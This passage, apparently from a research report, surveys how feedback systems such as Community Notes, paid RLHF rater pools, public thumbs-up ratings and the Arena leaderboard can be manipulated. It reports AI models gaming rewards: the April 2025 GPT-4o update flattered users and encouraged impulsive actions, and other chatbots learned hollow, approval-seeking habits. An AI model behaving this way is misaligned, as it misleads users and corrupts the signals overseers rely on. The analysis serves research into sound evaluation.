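The results depend on simulated raters. Truong and colleagues modeled them with the same equation the algorithm uses, with a single dimension of bias, which should have made the algorithm's task easier. Real raters disagree along several dimensions, so the algorithm's errors could be larger in practice, even when raters are honest.

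The assumption about hostile raters is less realistic. Twelve percent of a typical month's participants would be about 73,000 accounts, all working against helpful notes in general, and nobody has documented anything close to that. A group that cares about one politician needs far fewer accounts, because it has to outweigh only the people who rate notes on that politician's posts.

The study by Truong and colleagues covers the core rating model, the publication thresholds and the rater filter. Selvam and colleagues list further defenses that X runs, including detection of raters who act together, a model that predicts whether a note's status will flip, and a waiting period before a note appears. Truong and colleagues did not report testing these, so the 12% figure describes the core system without X's other defenses. The core still matters because other platforms have adopted it and may not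 have the additional defenses.

In a 2026 analysis written with members of X's team, Selvam and colleagues found that a small number of ratings could move some notes across the threshold. X has since deployed mitigations.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to require stronger support before publishing a note, and X has already tightened its rating thresholds. A higher threshold makes bad notes harder to promote, but it also hides more good notes and makes suppression easier, because opponents have to offset less support to keep a note from being published.

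Waiting periods give more people time to rate a note before the public sees it. X holds notes for 30 to 60 minutes, according to Laprevotte. That is short compared with a median of six hours, but it delays honest notes as much as dishonest ones, at a time when a false post may be spreading fastest.

Detecting raters who act together avoids slowing everyone down. But sincere allies also follow the same accounts and rate the same notes in the same way, so a detector strict enough to catch a small group like the one in Britain would also remove some of them. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in published notes from one side. An operator would then need to know which side each note was on, and the algorithm's own estimates of this become unreliable during an attack.

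X also sometimes shows notes to users at random, so that people who did not choose to take part in a dispute can rate them, and labels these ratings separately. This partly restores a protection from the experiment by Allen and colleagues, whose raters could not choose which headlines to judge. But it also demands more of raters' limited attention, and some of the users selected will know little about the subject.

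In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte proposes publishing by precedent to reduce the number of good notes that wait for ratings. The method compares a new note with notes that X has already published, using eight measures of support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. To qualify, a note must do at least as well as five earlier published notes on all eight measures. It must also have a minimum amount of support, and no rejected note may match or beat it on every measure. It must still qualify after one strong opposing rating is added.

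Laprevotte replayed X's ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The rule approved 75.4% of the notes that X had published and another 35,945 that X had not. It approved the notes they had in common a median of 0.9 hours before X published them. Randomly chosen raters found the additional notes about as helpful as those that only X had published (85.8% versus 86.5% positive ratings), but less helpful than X's published notes overall (90.8%).

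About a third of the additional notes that the rule approved early, before X finalized its decisions, no longer qualified once all the ratings were in. X could keep checking the notes and withdraw those that failed, but readers would already have seen those notes.

The rule also changes which kind of manipulation is easier. Laprevotte simulated established accounts that added ratings to a note, using a reconstruction of X's core algorithm without its other defenses:

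| Simulated attempt | Core algorithm alone | Core algorithm plus precedent rule |
|---|---|---|
| One account hides a published note | 24.4% succeed | 5.6% succeed |
| Five accounts promote an undecided note | 4.0% succeed | 17.7% succeed |

A stricter version of the rule, which discounts one supporting rating, lowers the second success rate to 11.9%. But it cuts the number of additional notes to 19,927 and the median time saved to about ten minutes. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether missing or misleading corrections pose the greater risk to a platform.

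The precedent rule also depends on earlier decisions being sound. If raters shared a mistake, or a group pushed bad notes through, the resulting notes become part of the standard for new ones. Laprevotte tested the rule on old ratings, so the raters had no chance to adapt to it.

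## Paid rater pools for human feedback

Community Notes has to work with whoever volunteers. A company that hires raters for RLHF can choose them, train them, assign their work and dismiss those who do it badly. But it usually has no correct answers to compare their ratings with, so many of its checks measure agreement instead of accuracy.

### How a company builds a pool

One well-documented early pool helped train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model that was better at following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a pool of about 40 contractors hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

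In a screening test, candidates flagged toxic, violent or otherwise sensitive text, ranked several answers to the same request, and wrote their own answers to sensitive requests. They also said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive text. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They treated these cutoffs as flexible and made the final selection subjectively.

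The contractors then received training, written instructions and access to a chat room where researchers answered questions. For each request, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. Ranking saves time because a single ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

The reward model learns from these pairs. It gives each answer a score *r*, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

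1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

If answer A scores one point higher than the other answer, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, so the scores also reflect any habit raters have of choosing the longer answer.

Instructions can shift every rater's ratings in the same direction. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when rating training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Cooperative raters follow such instructions, so a poor one affects the whole pool.

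The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed on 77.3%, so high agreement is weak evidence of careful selection. The second group had produced no training data, but it preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The result held for new raters, although OpenAI had recruited and paid them in much the same way.

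Operators also hide test questions with known answers among the real tasks, and use attention checks that anyone who reads the instructions should pass. They can then remove raters who fail too often. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for further screening.

AI companies publish little about their current pools, so much of the recent evidence comes from academics who recruit through online marketplaces. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred of them had collected written answers from crowds, including 58 who had done so to evaluate AI output and 38 to train machine-learning models. About half had used Prolific, and about half Mechanical Turk. Workers on these sites choose their tasks, are paid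 per task, and usually have no contact with the researcher beyond written instructions.

### What the checks assume

Hidden test questions, like the rater filter in Community Notes, can miss someone who misreports on only a few subjects. A rater who recognizes the test questions can also answer them correctly and misreport on the rest. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst case a single strategic rater can badly distort the model that some RLHF methods produce. Most hired raters have little reason to try to distort a model.

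Agreement checks assume that raters make independent mistakes. Suppose each rater has the same chance *p* of choosing the better of two answers. Two independent raters then agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

By this formula, 72.6% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 84% of the time. But raters who share a habit can agree more often even if they are less accurate.

Suppose nine of ten raters always choose the longer answer, which is better in 70% of pairs, while the tenth reads carefully and always chooses the better one. The nine always agree with one another, but the careful rater agrees with them on only 70% of pairs. An operator that required 75% agreement with colleagues would remove the careful rater and keep the nine who are wrong 30% of the time.

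Comparing raters with experts avoids this problem if the experts don't share the habit, but the two may disagree for legitimate reasons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers chose the same answer as Scale AI's raters 38% of the time for one writing task and 46% for another, where random guessing would have given 25%. They disagreed partly because some answers were nearly equal in quality. The paper calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how they rate. The second group of raters in the InstructGPT experiment reduced this danger but couldn't reveal quirks that both groups shared.

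### When raters ask a chatbot

Raters paid per task can work faster by using chatbots. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarize text. The rate may not apply to other work, because summarizing is easy to hand to a chatbot.

Chatbots also make raters less independent. Xu and Malkin found that answers they suspected of coming from AI averaged 0.54 on an automated measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.35 for the rest. An agreement check could therefore favor raters who use a chatbot over those who don't.

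Attention checks may not catch automated raters. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested a program that used a language model to answer whole surveys. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each, and found that 10 to 52 false respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. That small number was enough only because the race was close, but comparisons between two good answers are often close too.

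Westwood's tests show that passing an attention check no longer proves a respondent is human, but they don't measure how many programs have entered real panels. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that a false respondent on a managed platform would need to build an account history and avoid detection across many surveys. They also point out that Westwood withheld the code, so others can't check the results. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the question, but they are right that lasting in a panel is different from passing one survey.

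### How common AI answers are

Estimates from 2026 of the share of non-human responses differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study funded by Prolific, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as likely non-human, and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the flagged responses were of poor quality, while chatbots the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures. The flagged accounts were therefore probably old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots.

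Prolific's detector correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI agents and 124 completed by people. But the researchers knew which agents they were testing. Westwood also told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the detector.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI-detection tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. When people took the tests in person, 2.4% failed. However, people may pay more attention in person than at home, so some of the online failures could come from careless humans.

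In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used workers' ChatGPT histories instead of relying on a detector of suspicious answers. They obtained the histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched the conversations to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. An AI classifier then judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer.

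About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of submissions. The share of assisted submissions did not detectably rise over more than three years. The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the group, made 64% of the assisted submissions.

This is the strongest evidence that the problem is small on Prolific, but it has gaps. Three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month, and the study couldn't include those conversations. People who cheat often may also be less willing to share their histories. Choosing weekly ChatGPT users could instead make the estimate too high for Prolific as a whole. AI help was more common in longer and better-paid studies, so the rate could be higher in demanding rating work.

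Mechanical Turk looks much worse than Prolific. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same short survey to about 50 American workers on each platform, all with approval rates above 98%. They suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, so high approval rates had not screened out the suspected AI users. Nearly 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants, and none of those on Prolific, had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. The samples are small and the researchers couldn't confirm who had used AI, but such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

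### Which countermeasures help

Approval rates give operators little information, partly because researchers approve almost all submissions. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. They also paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies whose instructions were known to prohibit AI.

Many researchers treat unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use, but it may be unreliable. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 64% of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use named it as a signal. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish faster.

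Xu and Malkin found a record of repeated copying and pasting more useful for detecting AI use, though ordinary comprehension questions still helped. Only 67% of suspected AI users answered one such question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though the leading chatbots could answer it easily. The suspected users may have used AI for the written answers but clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

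| Countermeasure | Evidence | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask participants not to use AI | Suspected use on Prolific fell from 8% to 0% | The groups had 50 people each, so chance could explain the change |
| Block copying and pasting | Suspected use on Mechanical Turk fell from 84% to at least 27.5% | About 29% gave irrelevant or one-word answers |
| Exclude the heaviest AI users | Removing 5% of workers would cut assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4% | The operator must identify them first |
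| Choose a better platform | Suspected use was far lower on Prolific than on Mechanical Turk | Good results on one platform may not last |

The first two rows and the comparison of platforms come from Xu and Malkin, and the estimate for heavy users comes from Sehgal and colleagues. Veselovsky and colleagues also asked participants not to use a language model, but up to 24% used one anyway, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025).

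A platform must combine evidence from many studies to identify heavy users, because a single researcher sees too few of each person's answers. This approach suits a company with a permanent pool, which can follow the same raters for months.

AI help is harder to detect in the kind of feedback that RLHF needs most, because a rater's choice between two answers contains no writing style to analyze. Prolific's optional detector of AI help checks only open-ended text, but about 53% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

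*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, concludes that platform countermeasures like these may make cheating harder, but that nobody has independently validated them against people trying to evade them.

### Paying raters to tell the truth

A different approach is to design payments so that honest raters earn the most. This is hard when nobody knows the right answer, so peer prediction bases a rater's pay on how their report relates to another rater's.

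Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat*, tested the idea in 2014 with a game about Halloween candy. Several children visit the same house, which is equally likely to be type A or type B. At type A, 20% of the candies are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears. At type B, 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one random candy and reports which kind it was. The payment depends on that report and on the report of another child, chosen at random:

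| | You report M&M's | You report gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| **The other child reports M&M's** | $1.50 | $0.30 |
| **The other child reports gummy bears** | $0.10 | $1.20 |

Suppose the other child is honest. If you received M&M's, the house is probably type B, so there is a 58.9% chance that the other child also has M&M's. An honest report then earns an average of

0.589 × $1.50 + 0.411 × $0.10 = $0.92

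A false report would earn $0.67. If you received gummy bears, an honest report earns $0.90 and a false one $0.57. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody can earn more by changing only their own report.

But reporting M&M's every time is also an equilibrium. If everyone else does this, honestly reporting gummy bears earns you $0.30 instead of $1.50. When everyone reports M&M's, they all get the maximum payment, compared with an average of $0.91 when everyone is honest, and the operator learns nothing about the candy.

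Gao and colleagues had groups of three Mechanical Turk workers play this game for 20 rounds. The players couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of earlier reports. The share of games in which everyone followed the strategy of always reporting M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. At most about 5% of games ended with everyone reporting honestly.

Changing the payments did not restore honest reporting. When matching reports paid $1.50 for either candy, players in 36% of games settled on reporting gummy bears, which were slightly more common. The researchers then tried four-player games with payment rules that made identical reports unstable or unprofitable. These rules prevented most players from coordinating, but players did not settle on honest reporting in any game.

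Other players received a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them were honest in every round, compared with about 15% under the first peer-prediction rule. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the players with flat pay played alone and had nobody to imitate. In every version, the instructions also told players that they could claim either candy.

The bigger limitation is that answering honestly took players almost no effort. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) raises this objection and adds that the researchers didn't tell players that honesty was an equilibrium, although a real operator would have reason to tell them. A rater who has to read two long answers can save time by guessing, and flat pay does nothing to discourage that. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn from payments to coordinate on a useless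 answer, but it doesn't show that flat pay produces careful ratings.

### Later schemes

Newer forms of peer prediction compare reports across several tasks to remove the reward for always giving the same answer. In a simple version, a rater gains a point for matching a colleague on the same task and loses a point if their reports on two different tasks match. Raters who always report M&M's match both times and earn 1 − 1 = 0 points. With the candy probabilities above, honest raters match 63% of the time when they visit the same house and 50.5% of the time when they visit different ones, so they earn 0.125 points on average.

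This solves the problem of the empty answer, but all the raters could still swap the labels and earn just as much. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that a large class of schemes can't pay strictly more for honesty than for this kind of swap. Swapping would require unusual coordination, and an operator could detect it by including a few questions whose answers it already knows.

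A shared shortcut is a more practical danger. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites later work by Gao and colleagues, who pointed out that raters may earn more by coordinating on a feature the operator didn't intend. Suppose two raters always choose the longer answer, which is listed first in half of the tasks. They match on every shared task and on half of the unrelated ones, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, four times the honest average in the candy example. Two raters who consult the same chatbot could gain similarly.

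Experiments with later schemes have had mixed results. Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that turn out to be more common than participants predicted. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey by John and colleagues in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices under this scheme than in a control group. They were probably being more honest, since few people would invent such admissions. But a later attempt to replicate another positive result for the scheme found no significant effect. A related method called peer betting did better in an online experiment where participants had to work to learn something before reporting it, which is closer to what raters do.

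Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models when reliable supervision is unavailable, rewarding honest and informative answers. Models don't get tired or hurry to the next paid task as human raters can, but they can make the same errors as each other, and a scoring rule based only on their answers may not distinguish a shared error from the truth.

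## Feedback and votes from the general public

A company can afford only a limited number of paid raters. A popular chatbot has far more users, and some will rate answers for free if there is a button for it. Developers use these ratings to train and rank models.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer. The developer can train a reward model on these votes to predict users' approval, and usually combines the model's score with other rewards.

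Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the best-known site where the public votes on AI models' answers. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation can't influence it. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use to predict a rater's choice between two answers.

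OpenAI screened and instructed the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, but members of the public decide for themselves whether to rate, what to ask and what counts as a good answer. Their prompts and preferences may reflect real use better than tasks that researchers invent, but the operator doesn't know why people vote as they do.

### Helpers and trolls

Meta ran into this problem with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to the American public in 2022. Crowdworkers judged 31% of a sample of users' messages to be poor. They rated 42% of those, or about 13% of the sample, as rude or inappropriate. The rest of the poor messages were off topic, nonsensical or otherwise unhelpful.

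In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to learn from helpful users and ignore the others. They simulated users who each labeled about ten messages as safe or unsafe, and trained a classifier on 200 of these labels. Half of the users were helpers, who labeled everything correctly, and half were trolls of various kinds. They then measured the classifier's error rate on 1,000 correctly labeled messages, weighting safe and unsafe messages equally so that guessing would score 50%.

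Their filters train a classifier on part of the data and compare its predictions with users' labels on the rest. One filter removes each label that disagrees with the prediction. Another removes all of a user's labels if too many disagree. A combined filter removes the worst users first, then the remaining suspicious labels.

| Who joins the helpers | No filter | Remove labels | Remove users | Combined | Perfect filter |
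|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Trolls who reverse 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Careless users, with random labels 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Trolls who call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Trolls who submit only subtly unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

The combined filter works well against most trolls because a user's record contains more information than a single label. When a user disagrees with the classifier once, the classifier may be wrong, but a user who disagrees with it on eight labels out of ten is probably the one making mistakes. The filter also discards many correct labels. Against trolls who reversed their labels, only 54% of the labels it removed were wrong, but removing those helped the classifier more than losing the correct ones hurt it.

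Every filter made things worse against trolls whose messages were all subtly unsafe. Ju and colleagues suggest that the training data contained no correctly labeled examples of such messages, so the classifier could not learn that the labels were wrong. The rater filter in Community Notes has a similar weakness because it also measures raters against a consensus they helped form.

The researchers also tested the idea on 527 real messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. Scoring each message together with the same user's other messages identified poor messages better than scoring it alone. But these users had not labeled anything, so the test shows that bad behavior clusters by user, not that the filters can detect false feedback from real people. Methods that use a person's record also need several contributions from each account, and they would have little data on each one if people could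 easily replace their accounts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of user feedback would have happened even without trolls. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

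OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total rewards are

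honest: 0.8 − 0.3*w*, flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The honest answer scores higher as long as the weight *w* is below one third. At 30% it scores 0.71 against 0.69, but at 40% it scores 0.68 against 0.72. Several small shifts in the balance can therefore combine to reverse what the model learns, even if none would do so alone.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company launched the update because of the positive response from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

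The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model. If users approve of flattery, a flattering model will get a high reward in training and then do well in the trial. A trial with more users would have given a more precise measure of their approval, but it would not have revealed the problem.

After monitoring the model for two days following its launch, OpenAI concluded that it was not behaving as intended. On Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

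OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report how much each change contributed. User ratings were probably one cause among several. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Nobody had attacked the system. Users who liked an answer used the button to say so, as intended, and training made the model better at producing answers that people liked in the moment. The model exploited human approval much as the generator in DeepMind's debate experiments exploited an AI judge.

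### What a thumbs-up measures

Evidence from other systems makes this explanation more plausible. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot partly on predictions of when users would react with "Love", which users had often given to warm goodbyes. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on this prediction, and to 2.8% with a heavier one. Only the more heavily weighted version began to say goodbye repeatedly. The smaller weight limited the problem, but the researchers did not consider it solved.

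While developing chatbots with customizable characters, Meta found several reasons why user approval is a poor guide to quality. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often don't press thumbs-up when a model asks a clarifying question, but do press it when they then get a concrete answer. A model trained on these ratings learns to give a long answer right away instead of asking what the user meant. Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common.

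Approval rates also differ between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict ratings from the activity instead of the quality of the answer. It can also score a poor answer too highly because the user liked earlier ones.

At first the predictions had looked reliable, agreeing closely in a small study with Meta's main reward model about which versions were better. But the models in that study had not been trained to maximize the predictions, so the agreement was not guaranteed to hold once models were trained that way. After an unsuccessful experiment, Meta stopped using the predictions as a direct reward and kept them as one of several scores for ranking draft answers. This is safer because ranking drafts is less likely than training to uncover new ways to win approval.

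OpenAI responded to its failure by adding sycophancy tests and committing to block launches over behavior problems even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let interested users try some models early. These volunteers could notice problems that staff miss, but their tastes may differ from those of other users.

### Developers as participants in Arena

Most Arena voters gain nothing from the outcome, but a high rank brings a developer publicity and customers. Developers can influence the ranking without voting, because they choose which models to enter.

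In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a site that ranks models by public votes. LMArena later said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then updated its policies and added the version that Meta had released to the public.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. The researchers found that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Developers could see each variant's score and publish only the best. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops competing models, so they had an interest in the ranking. Arena's operator also had an interest in defending it.

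Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are identical, because each score contains some luck. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models scored between those.

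The operator, Arena, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference in their scores was statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher score still benefits from the noise.

The benefit of picking the best of several variants shrinks as votes increase, because more votes reduce the error in each score. The copies' margins of about 20 points either way correspond to a standard error of about 10. If errors are normally distributed, the best of ten identical entries will score about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, and the best of 27 about two. With these margins, luck would therefore add about 15 points for ten variants and 20 for 27. In Arena's own simulation, with 3,000 votes per variant, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests.

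These figures are far below the gain of about 100 points that Singh and colleagues report from simulating ten variants. Their paper also gives a figure of about 50 points for 20 variants, which is hard to reconcile with the first. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that its result depends on the assumed size of those differences. Arena thinks benchmarks should help developers find their best model.

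This answers the objection about luck better than the one about tailoring. New votes will correct a variant's score if it was high by chance. But a variant tailored to Arena's voters will keep winning their votes, even if it is no more accurate or useful elsewhere.

Access to Arena's data makes it easier to tailor a model to the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test prompts drawn from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters. The result is still evidence that training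 on Arena data can improve a model's score on Arena-style prompts much more than its general ability.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, adopts some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers see private results and may withdraw an unreleased model |
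| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Any developer may test several, if Arena has capacity |
| Remove the same share of proprietary and open models | No quota |
| Give models a fair share of comparisons | Usually equal chances, but more for new and leading models |
| List all removed models | A public list of retired models |

Arena also marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive if the developer tested the model anonymously before release. It had originally promised to do this only for developers who tested more than ten models in parallel. The scoring formula now corrects for differences in how often models appear. Developers who show a model on Arena shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, which addresses the confusion over Llama 4. But developers can still try many variants and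 publish only the favorite.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 the site strengthened two filters on votes. One discards repeated copies of very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. The other removes conversations in which users tried to find out which model they were talking to. That September the site began excluding people with statistically unusual voting patterns. The changelog describes their votes as arbitrary, but it doesn't report how many honest voters with unusual tastes the filter removes.

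These filters can't make the ranking of nearly tied models reliable. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes with the most influence on Arena's ranking. Removing 0.003% of all votes, or one or two in a set of 50,000, was enough to change which model came first. Losing the same number at random would rarely matter as much, and the leading models must have been nearly tied. Still, first place alone is weak evidence that a model is better. Rankings from MT-bench, which used expert raters and carefully written prompts, were more stable.

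Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents by what happens during real tasks, including whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. These signals may be more informative than a vote between two answers. But developers who know what Arena measures can still train their models to produce favorable signals, just as they can to win votes.

### Why an average rewards exaggeration

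Arena's developers and the users of GPT-4o influenced an outcome without misreporting any preference. A participant can also gain by misreporting preferences, and the size of the gain depends on the rule that combines the reports.

Suppose five people rate how detailed a chatbot's answers should be on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and each prefers a result as close as possible to their own number. If the operator uses the mean, honest reports give

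(4 + 5 + 5 + 6 + 7) / 5 = 5.4

The person who wants 7 can report 10 instead, which moves the mean from 5.4 to 6.0, closer to what they want. Without the upper limit of 10, they could report 15 and get exactly 7.

The median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, stays at 5 whether the last person reports 7, 10 or 1,000. If someone wants a result above the median, raising their report changes nothing, and lowering it far enough can only move the result further from what they want. The reverse is true for someone who wants a lower result. The median is therefore strategyproof in this setting, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

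The drawback of this protection is that the median ignores how far people are from the middle. If the last person truly wanted 10, the median would still be 5.

The median also depends on each person having only one account. If the person who wants 7 opens two more accounts and reports 10 from both, the seven reports are 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 10 and 10, and the median rises to 6. A strategyproof rule removes the benefit of lying in a single report, but a person can still gain by submitting more reports.

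### What strategyproof training costs

Training a model from preferences is harder than choosing one number, because answers differ in many ways. Kleine Buening and colleagues analyze a setting where *k* raters each compare pairs of answers. An algorithm estimates what each rater values, then looks for the policy (the model's way of choosing answers) with the highest average value across raters.

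They prove that, under one such method, a single strategic rater can make the resulting policy worth almost nothing to the group, given enough data, even when another policy would have been worth nearly the maximum possible. In their example, one rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anybody. The method counts the exaggerated preference as if it were sincere, just as the mean counted the report of 10.

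Making the method strategyproof can do just as much harm. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can in the worst case produce a policy worth only 1/*k* as much as the best one. The proof uses a classic voting result, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

To see where 1/*k* comes from, suppose ten raters choose between answers A and B, and the rule always follows the first rater. That rater values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The rule picks A, whose average value is 0.1, although B's is 0.999. A rule that always chooses between the same two answers can do equally badly when both are nearly worthless and a third is excellent.

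With 40 raters, under the same bound, the chosen policy could be worth as little as 2.5% of the best one. The theorem shows only that such a case exists for every strategyproof method, not that it is common. If all ten raters had preferred B, following the first rater would have been harmless. The first result also concerns what a rater could do, and most raters may lack both the knowledge and the motive to do it. Neither theorem gives an estimate of how much a real system would lose.

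### A median for many features

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids the worst case under additional assumptions. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer and how uncertain that estimate is. It then takes the median across raters for each feature. Finally, it chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable values consistent with the uncertainty, which keeps it from relying on a poorly estimated value.

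The guarantee requires that the value of an answer be a weighted sum of known features and that the model be able to adjust each feature independently. The model could not do this if, for instance, more detail always made answers less clear. Each rater must also compare answers varied enough to reveal the rater's preferences about any policy the method might choose.

Under these conditions, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of comparisons per rater. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. If every rater is honest, the policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount that grows roughly as

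√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

The first term reflects the difference between the median and the mean and shrinks as more raters join. The second reflects errors in estimating what each rater wants and grows with the number of raters. If that number doubles, an operator needs four times as many comparisons from each rater to keep the second term constant.

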